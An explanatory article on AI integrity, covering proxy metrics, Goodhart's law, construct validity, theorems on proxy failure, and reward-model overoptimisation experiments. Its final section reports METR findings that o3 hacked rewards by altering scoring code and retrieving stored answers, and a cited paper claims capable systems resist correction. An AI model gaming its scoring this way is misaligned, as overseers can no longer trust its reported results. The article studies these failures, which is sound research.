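# Integrity in AI systems: appropriate data use and success metrics that match the designers' goals

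## What integrity means for an AI system's data and measures of success

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from recorded data to score well on a numerical measure, but the people who commission them usually want a result that no number captures directly. For example, a bank wants borrowers who will repay their loans, but its records have no column for "creditworthiness", so it trains a model (a program that finds patterns in past records) to predict the chance that an applicant will miss a payment. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses this example to explain problem formulation, the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. The missed payment is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that the bank cannot measure directly. Many proxies work well enough, but problems arise from the proxy gap, the difference between what the proxy rewards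 and what the goal requires.

An AI system has integrity if it meets two conditions. First, the people who build and run it have permission to use its data, and the data are fit for the purpose. Second, its success metric, the number people use to judge it in training, in testing or in use, tracks the designers' goal. The designers are the people and the organisation that decide what the system is for and how to measure its success. A hospital can have every patient's consent and still train its model towards the wrong outcome. Choosing a good metric also doesn't justify using data that a company had no right to take.

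### Other meanings of the word

"Integrity" has no settled meaning in AI. In computer security, it is one of the three properties of a secure system, along with confidentiality and availability. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, an April 2025 essay in Schneier on Security by the security writer Bruce Schneier with Davi Ottenheimer, extends the term from preventing tampering to the accuracy, completeness and quality of data. This broader definition is close to fitness for purpose, but it does not include the designers' goal.

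Two 2026 papers with the main title *AI Integrity* define the term differently. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. Lee (2026) applies it to a system's "Authority Stack", a layered hierarchy of values, standards of evidence, preferred sources and criteria for selecting data, which must stay free of corruption and open to verification. Social media companies also have "integrity teams" that work against spam, fake accounts and organised manipulation. A hospital model that nobody has tampered with and that applies its values consistently could meet both papers' definitions and still send nurses to the wrong patients.

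### From the goal to the number

A hypothetical hospital has money for nurses to phone, visit and arrange appointments for 500 of its 40,000 patients. It wants a model to choose the 500, with the goal of making patients healthier.

The designers first turn the goal into a concept, "need for extra care". They assume that the patients in greatest need will gain the most from a nurse. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this assumption in real models of this type in the United States. The assumption can fail because phone calls may change little for a patient in the last weeks of a terminal illness, who needs a great deal of care. Someone with newly diagnosed diabetes needs less care today but might gain years of life.

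The patient records don't show medical need, but they do include bills, so the designers use next year's bill as the target variable. The target variable, also called the label, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. American health systems have made this choice in practice. But a patient without insurance, or without an employer who allows time off, can be very ill and still run up a small bill.

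Training then requires a formula for how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the bill of patient $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $n$ is the number of patients. Squaring gives large misses enormous weight. One patient whose bill the model misses by $100,000 adds as much to the sum as 10,000 patients whose bills it misses by $1,000 each. Training therefore bends the model towards rare, huge bills, for transplants or for months in hospital after a car crash, which no nurse's phone call would have prevented.

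The hospital then tests the model by holding back some of its records and checking how well the model predicts bills it has not seen. If the model predicts a small bill for the very ill patient whose bill was small, that prediction counts as a success. Passi and Barocas make the general point in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) that when the same process has mislabelled the training data and the test data, the test cannot reveal the model's mistakes.

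Last, the hospital's board wants one figure each quarter and picks the fall in spending on enrolled patients. Patients tend to enter the programme after an expensive year, and cheaper years tend to follow expensive ones, so the figure would look good even if the nurses never called. If the managers' budget depends on the figure, they also have a reason to enrol people who are about to get better anyway.

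### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writing about that temptation goes back to the 1970s. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Manheim and Garrabrant add that people now use the term "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* takes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities.

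The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably described the problem before Goodhart. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts him first and treats the two discoveries as independent. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers. As a result, the scores no longer measured how much the children had learned, and the teaching itself shifted towards the test. Campbell counted both as losses, while Goodhart's sentence covers only the first.

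Both laws concern optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system, or the people running it, push to raise a metric. The gap between bills and illness in the invented hospital needs no such pressure, because it is there on the first day. A designer who checks before launch that a proxy and a goal move together has dealt with that problem, and has not yet learned what will happen once people or machines start to push. (The formal treatment of proxies takes up when pushing does damage.)

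### When records change purpose

Real chains of proxies can be longer than the hospital's and less deliberate. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on six months that one of its two authors spent inside the data science team of an American company in 2017. It follows a project at a subsidiary given the pseudonym CarCorp, which sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The project manager wanted better leads, and the staff decided that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, because market research indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely.

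CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many fell in the range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the 500 cutoff. The best models separated those cases slightly better than chance, and the company halted the project. By then, one of its business analysts attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another. The project had come to treat predicting the score as the problem to solve, although nobody had settled whether a score above 500 made a good lead.

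CarCorp used credit score ranges because the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American statute, barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's explicit consent. People had no reason to give that consent to a company that made no lending decisions, so CarCorp relied on self-reported figures and ranges from third parties. The consent requirement thus led the company to use a cruder proxy. This is not an argument against the requirement, but it does mean that designers need to consider data and metrics together.

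More often, records are available but were collected for a different purpose. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, describes a study of which entries in a medical record best predict a future stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The researchers had billing codes rather than a direct record of strokes, and a code appears only after a person has gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the diagnosis. The model had therefore largely identified people who use a lot of health care. Billing departments keep these codes to get paid, and the codes may be sound for that purpose.

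Accurate data can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month period. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefit as a result. Both payments were real, but their sum overstated the claimant's monthly income. Purpose limitation, the legal rule that an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, helps determine whether a reuse is allowed, but the organisation still needs to check separately whether the data measure the right thing.

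### Whose goal

Organisations often state one goal and act on another, and neither necessarily matches the interests of users or the public. CarCorp's project manager spoke of improving leads for customers and, in the same interview, of what makes the company money. Passi and Barocas read the underlying aim as keeping dealers from leaving. The two aims overlap, since dealers stay for good leads. But the borrowers' interests do not appear in the goals or the measures, none of which recorded whether a buyer got a loan on affordable terms.

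The same paper describes a starker case in American college admissions, called "financial-aid leveraging". A college takes a $20,000 scholarship, which would cover full tuition for one poor student at some schools, and splits it into four discounts for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. If each of the four still pays $15,000 a year, the college takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts which applicants a discount will sway works very well for raising revenue, but it works against a public promise to award places on merit, and poorer applicants with equal qualifications lose out.

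This matters for anyone who claims that a metric has failed. If the invented hospital says it wants healthier patients but in practice wants lower spending, its billing proxy may closely track the goal it acts on. An outsider who compares the metric with the stated goal will find a gap, but the board may see nothing to fix. A system can therefore meet both conditions of integrity and still harm people whose interests its designers never adopted. That harm is not a measurement error, because better measurement would not prevent it.

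### Construct validity

When designers do want what they say they want, they can check a proxy with long-standing methods from the social sciences. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of measurement models, which link something observable to something unobservable, and gives the example of an employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, five of which are most relevant here.

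| Kind of validity | The question | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Bills omit illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Compare predicted bills with a tested index of illness |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up other concepts by accident? | Bills also vary with insurance cover |
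| Predictive | Does it forecast related facts that did not go into it? | See whether patients with high predicted bills have worse blood pressure |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Find out who gets a nurse and who goes without |

The other two are face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept). Reliability comes before any of these. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model inferred his effectiveness from pupils' test scores and gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it was probably not measuring his teaching.

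These checks can support a measure to a degree but never certify it, and some can mislead. Two scores for the risk of reoffending will agree if both count arrests as crimes, but their agreement doesn't show how many crimes went without an arrest. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, a specialist in educational testing, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. A medical bill, for example, can be a valid measure for an accountant but a poor one for a nurse. He also warns against treating consequences as a separate type of validity. If a bad outcome stems from a faulty measure, the measure needs work, but if it stems from an accurate one, the problem is one of social policy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the vocabulary of validity to language models that grade text in place of human judges.

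### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how often proxies diverge from goals in practice varies widely in strength. Mathematical theory can prove that a gap must open under given assumptions, but not that real systems meet those assumptions. In experiments on AI models, researchers can increase optimisation pressure step by step and watch the score diverge from the goal, but the "goal" is usually just a second, better measure. Field experiments randomly assign real users to different versions of a product, which gives good evidence of a metric's effects on those users during the weeks or months the experiment ran.

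The most direct evidence comes from comparing a deployed system's scores with the real outcomes it should have improved. Such comparisons are scarce because they require someone to have both the scores and independent records of what happened to people. Company documents and public inquiries can explain why managers kept a metric they doubted, which cannot be learned from a dataset. But they tend to surface after something has gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Records of rules and audits can show that a regulator fined a company for a breach, but not whether other companies changed their practices in response.

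## Theory: when pursuing a proxy stops serving the goal

Goodhart's law describes a tendency but doesn't specify when a proxy will fail or how badly. Mathematical work since 2018 gives more definite answers. In some models, raising the metric keeps improving results on the real goal, but by less than the score suggests. In others, those results stop improving or end up worse than they were at the start. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the metric and on what a system can sacrifice to raise it.

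### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four mechanisms, which often occur together. Their examples are mostly wind gauges, school tests and a bounty on cobras, so matching a mechanism to a deployed AI system takes some interpretation.

**Regressional.** Anyone who selects by an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. The New York teacher's erratic scores are an example of such errors. A school district that paid bonuses to each year's top scorers would reward luck as well as good teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect metric.

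**Extremal** failure can occur when pushing a metric takes a system into conditions unlike those in which the designers saw the metric and the goal move together. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that large platforms mostly rank content by clicks, watch time or similar measures. Among people who watch for twenty minutes an evening, extra minutes may well mean better videos, but the same may not be true for someone who watches for six hours.

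In the causal case, the designers' own action can break the link between metric and goal. A wind model may identify a good site for windmills, but building enough of them will slow the wind there. Similarly, an automated trading strategy that looks profitable on past prices may stop being profitable once a firm uses it at scale, because large orders move prices.

In the **adversarial** case, other people with goals of their own respond to the metric. Social media platforms rank posts partly by likes and shares, so some users buy fake accounts to like and share their posts. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

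The remedy depends on why the proxy stops serving the goal. Averaging a teacher's scores over several years reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't address fake accounts.

### What a high score predicts

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose the metric is the goal plus an error, $M = G + e$. The goal and the error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and both have a mean of zero. The best prediction of the goal from a score of $m$ is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $G$ and $M$ divided by the variance of $M$. Because the error is independent of the goal, that covariance is just the variance of $G$, so

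$$E[G \mid M=m] = m \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the goal. If the goal and the error each have variance 1, a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5. If the error variance is 2 instead, the same score predicts a goal value of 1.0.

A higher score still predicts a better result, however high the score goes. Someone who can see only the metric does best by picking the top scorers, but should expect their results to fall short of their scores. Raw scores can misrank people, however, when the metric measures some more precisely than others. With an error variance of 0.25, a score of 2.5 predicts a goal value of 2.0, which beats the 1.5 predicted by a score of 3 with an error variance of 1. Ranking by raw scores therefore puts too many poorly measured people at the top.

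### Heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. Many real quantities, including financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the assumption that the goal and the error are independent and studied the case where the error has a heavy tail. They represented optimisation pressure by selecting an ever smaller fraction of top scorers.

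In one example, an item's score is its goal value, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error whose chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks in proportion to $1/x^4$. Errors that exceed a high threshold do so by an average of a third of that threshold. Suppose only items that score at least 10 are kept. A worthless item, with a goal value of 0, needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and the worthless items that pass have an average score of 13.3. A perfect item, with a goal value of 1, needs an error of only 9, but the perfect items that pass have a lower average score of 13. As the threshold rises further, the average goal value of the items kept falls back toward the average for all items.

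El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for how selective a designer can safely be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between metric and goal before any selection, selecting on the metric can stop serving the goal once the selected fraction falls below about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$. The designer can safely pick roughly the top half with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with a correlation of 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

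These alarming figures are specific to the combination of a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed error. With normal errors, the paper's rough rule implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches about one item in 50 billion. In another example, where both the goal and the error have heavy tails, harm begins at around one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb predicts one in 256. A high correlation is therefore little evidence of safety unless one also knows what the largest errors look like.

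El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system with a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The designers' metric underestimates this drift. Although the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings, the setting with the highest metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best available setting scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the result suggestive but say it is not compelling evidence about real systems.

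### Strong, weak and benign forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens as the threshold on the metric rises without limit.

| Outcome | Correlation of metric and goal among top scorers | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
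| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The normal example is benign because the very highest scorers keep improving as a group, even though small differences in their scores are almost no help in telling who is better.

The labels vary between papers. In the 2024 paper, "strong" meant a negative correlation among top scorers, so the heavy-tailed example counts as strong there. Under the 2025 definitions it is only weak, because the goal returns to its ordinary average and never reaches its minimum. The sign convention for the error also varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduce the error as $G = M + \xi$, so $\xi$ is negative when the metric overstates the goal. Their proofs go back to $M = G + \xi$, which makes $\xi$ positive in the same case, so anyone who applies a result about large positive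 errors has to check which equation it uses.

The main advance in the 2025 paper is that it drops independence. In practice errors often depend on the goal. The people who write the emptiest articles, for instance, may work hardest on the headlines. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, then for a high bar $m$

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx m \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,e)}.$$

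With zero covariance, this is the earlier fraction. If the goal's variance is 1 and the error's is 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 under independence, 0.6 with a covariance of 0.5, and 1 with a covariance of −0.5. The negative covariance raises the fraction because good items tend to have errors that lower their scores, so a high score is stronger evidence that an item is good. The category stays benign in all three cases.

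Heavy-tailed errors give a different result in a case constructed by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where the worst items tend to have the largest errors. As the bar $m$ rises, the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum, roughly as $(\eta/m)^{k-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $k$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and a bar of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 when $k$ is 3 and about 0.0001 when $k$ is 5. A lighter tail therefore lowers the expected goal more, the opposite of the independent case.

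Light tails don't guarantee safety either if the goal and the error are dependent and not jointly normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example. The metric measures very good and very bad items perfectly, but for mediocre items, with goal values between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of the goal. Yet almost everything above a high threshold is mediocre, because genuine scores of 10 are much rarer than scores of 10 produced by error.

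Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. For example, if one answer in 10,000 mistakenly received a reward of a million, the language model's average reward would rise by 100, though its behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit.

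Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards. In experiments on other reward models, however, answers have gotten worse as the reward rose. The researchers suspect that the errors in those cases depended on the goal, and say that independence between the two seems to fail in practice.

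### A limit on general-purpose AI?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these results in a broader argument. It argues that training never fully achieves the objective developers write down, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that this objective never captures everything the developers want. A general-purpose system therefore always has a proxy gap, and nobody can measure the tails of that gap because nobody can write down the true goal. The paper calls the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default under continued optimisation, and adds that capable systems acting on their own will tend to resist correction. It concludes that developers need a "principled limit" on optimisation, which they could set by, for example, stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

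The existence of a gap between the proxy and the goal is hard to dispute, but not knowing the gap's tails is a weak reason to expect heavy ones. Maier and colleagues concede that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They are pessimistic because human preferences are complicated, so the gap can grow in many directions. But a sum of independent light-tailed errors is itself light-tailed, however many there are. The limited evidence from the two open reward models also points towards light tails, although dependence could still cause problems.

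Setting a limit is also difficult if the breaking point can't be located in advance, because developers can't tell whether the limit lies before or after it. They could instead monitor the goal during training and stop when it starts to fall. Maier and colleagues would answer that this comes too late if the system can already prevent its developers from stopping it. That is a serious objection, but it rests on claims about how capable systems behave, which the tail theorems neither assume nor prove. The mathematics supports leaving a margin and checking results as optimisation proceeds, but it doesn't supply a general limit.

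### Proxies that cannot mislead

Another approach is to require that improving the proxy never makes the true goal worse. Skalse and colleagues study this requirement in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from numerical rewards. They call a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if some policy earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

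"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true values of cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point for each clean room. The proxy is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

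Even the safe version becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom with a probability of 60%, and otherwise does nothing, has an average proxy score of 1.2 and an average true value of 1.5. It scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen, which scores 1, but is worth less, since cleaning the kitchen has a true value of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. For any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies exist.

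This is a very high standard, because one bad pair of policies is enough to fail a proxy, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition because it is the less strict of the two. It is also closer to what an organisation needs to know, which is whether the system has made things worse than before.

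### Leaving out part of the job

A metric can also fail by measuring part of the goal perfectly and ignoring the rest. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before it became a concern in AI. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a job with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In their starkest case, the worker's costs depend only on total effort, so the worker can shift effort freely between the tasks. The worker will do a certain amount without any bonus, and the employer gains nothing if the unmeasured task receives no effort. Among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one sets the bonus at zero, because even a small bonus would lead the worker to put all their effort into the measured task.

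*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts, since both have to turn an intended goal into something they can enforce. But a fixed wage, which doesn't depend on measured performance, has no close counterpart in AI. It works because people do some unrewarded work anyway, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward to learn from.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem for AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The goal depends on several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Each attribute has a minimum possible level, and limited resources prevent the system from raising them all at once. The metric includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because, while any omitted attribute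 is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the metric.

They illustrate this with a stylised recommender system in which value comes from advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric because well-being is hard to measure. In the simulation, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

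A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the resulting state of the world either unachievable or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value.

A metric can go wrong even when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that is correct except that it gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate step. In its example, achieving the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a long wait before the next opportunity. The proxy gives a twentieth of that reward for every moment spent at the intermediate step. If the wait is long enough, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate step indefinitely and never pursue the goal.

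### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where simplified metrics replace someone's richer values, as when a person who wanted to be healthy comes to care about a daily step count. Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values it replaces. In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something has gone wrong but finds this explanation incomplete, because every proxy distorts, and people may still be better off with one if the alternative is too complicated to use. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

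The paper finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm both too weak and too strong. In one of its examples, total value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Limited resources restrict the possible combinations, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best possible total is about 6.6, with equal amounts of each. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Total value has then fallen from 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but risen slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, so it cannot predict whether value will fall or rise. It is too strong because it excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for such goals too.

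Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when something the metric omits is currently above its minimum and every achievable state in which it falls to that minimum is worse than the present. The earlier proof implies that, under this condition, maximising the metric will eventually leave things worse than they are now. To apply the condition, a university department that maximises its number of publications should ask whether its current papers have some significance, and whether any quantity of insignificant papers would make up for losing it.

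The same example gives two measures of loss. Compared with the best possible world, maximising happiness alone loses about 2.4. Compared with the starting point, it loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the worse one. An organisation deciding whether to pay for better measurement needs the comparison with the best possible world, because it shows how much is lost by using the proxy. The comparison with the starting point is more useful for deciding whether to switch off an existing system.

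This account explains much of what is wrong with value capture, but it assumes that the true goal stays fixed while the proxy diverges from it. In Nguyen's cases, the person's values change. Someone who now cares only about their step count will see no loss as long as it rises. Likewise, an organisation that comes to define success by its metric will no longer notice a proxy gap.

Neth also doubts the remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can keep making progress towards the goal if they regularly revise the metric to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the system wastes no resources and does not move too far between revisions. But designers who could measure what matters most at every stage would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests optimising until outcomes start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better metric. This requires designers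 only to tell whether outcomes are improving or worsening, though even that can be difficult if the harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes.

### Which case applies

The theorems all depend on facts about the goal that designers seldom know. Suppose the invented hospital selects the top 1.25% of its patients. If the errors in its metric are normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule requires a correlation of about 0.95 between metric and goal for the metric to remain informative among the selected patients. If the errors have heavy tails and the goal is bounded, the required correlation is about 0.9999. Rare, enormous medical bills make heavy tails plausible, but the hospital cannot find out whether the errors have them by testing how well its model predicts bills.

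More data of the same kind would not settle the question either. The largest errors are rare by definition, and even with tens of thousands of samples Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a heavier tail further out. Past records also predate any attempt to optimise the metric, so they contain few of the patients whom managers would enrol to meet a target. Several of the proofs describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. To find out which case it is in, the hospital would have to record the health of the patients its model selects, separately from their bills, and keep doing so after the managers' budget starts to depend on the result.

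## Experiments on AI models: training rewards and benchmark scores

The hypothetical hospital might wait years to learn whether its metric still tracked its patients' health. Researchers can run a similar check on language models in days, and they have done so mainly with the rewards used in training. Auditors have also recently checked some of the benchmark results that developers publish against what they are supposed to measure.

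### How a reward trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it on example answers, which gives them a model that follows instructions reasonably well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual next steps. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a reward model to predict them. It gives each answer a number $r$, and a common formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

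$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

An answer should win 73% of the time if it scores one point higher and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. In the final step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats many times without anyone reading most of the answers.

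This procedure uses a person's choice as a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's score as a proxy for that choice. People can prefer a wrong answer stated confidently to a correct one stated hesitantly. The reward model learned from the original language model's answers, but training makes the new answers less and less like them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this shift as a central difficulty of the method.

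For mathematics and programming, developers can compute the reward with a program instead of a reward model. For example, a language model asked to fix a bug earns its reward if the repaired code passes a set of tests, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But tests cover only what their author thought to check, and the model may have access to the files that produce its score.

### The curve that rises and then falls

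*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on learned rewards. The three OpenAI researchers tested how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

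They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's answers by a distance $d$, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. The gold score $R$, set at zero for the original model, followed

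$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they wear off. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With best-of-$n$, the formula puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than before optimisation. The researchers chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

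Bigger proxy models and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors performance on the goal would keep improving as the score rises. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

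The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. The proxy score also doesn't show when to stop training.

Collecting new human judgements as the model changes should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. They extrapolated this from the fitted curve and did not test it. Retraining in rounds resembles the regular revision of the metric in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies another partial remedy, combining several reward models instead of relying on one.

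*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that its gold standard was also a model. Making it larger than the proxies imitates a real difficulty, since human preferences are too complicated for a reward model to capture fully. But the gold model and the proxies had the same basic design, so they may have shared some mistakes. If both overrated long answers, for example, the gold score would have missed part of the damage. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers that serve them. The experiment assumed the labels were correct and tested only whether the reward model's scores stayed consistent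 with them.

### Reward hacking on coding tasks

Reward hacking, in which a trained model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is easier to study in programming because researchers can read the code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3, an OpenAI model, did this on two sets of software and research tasks. Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, looked for suspiciously high scores, used another model to flag doubtful runs, and read the flagged runs themselves. The hacks included altering the scoring code and retrieving an answer that the scoring program had stored.

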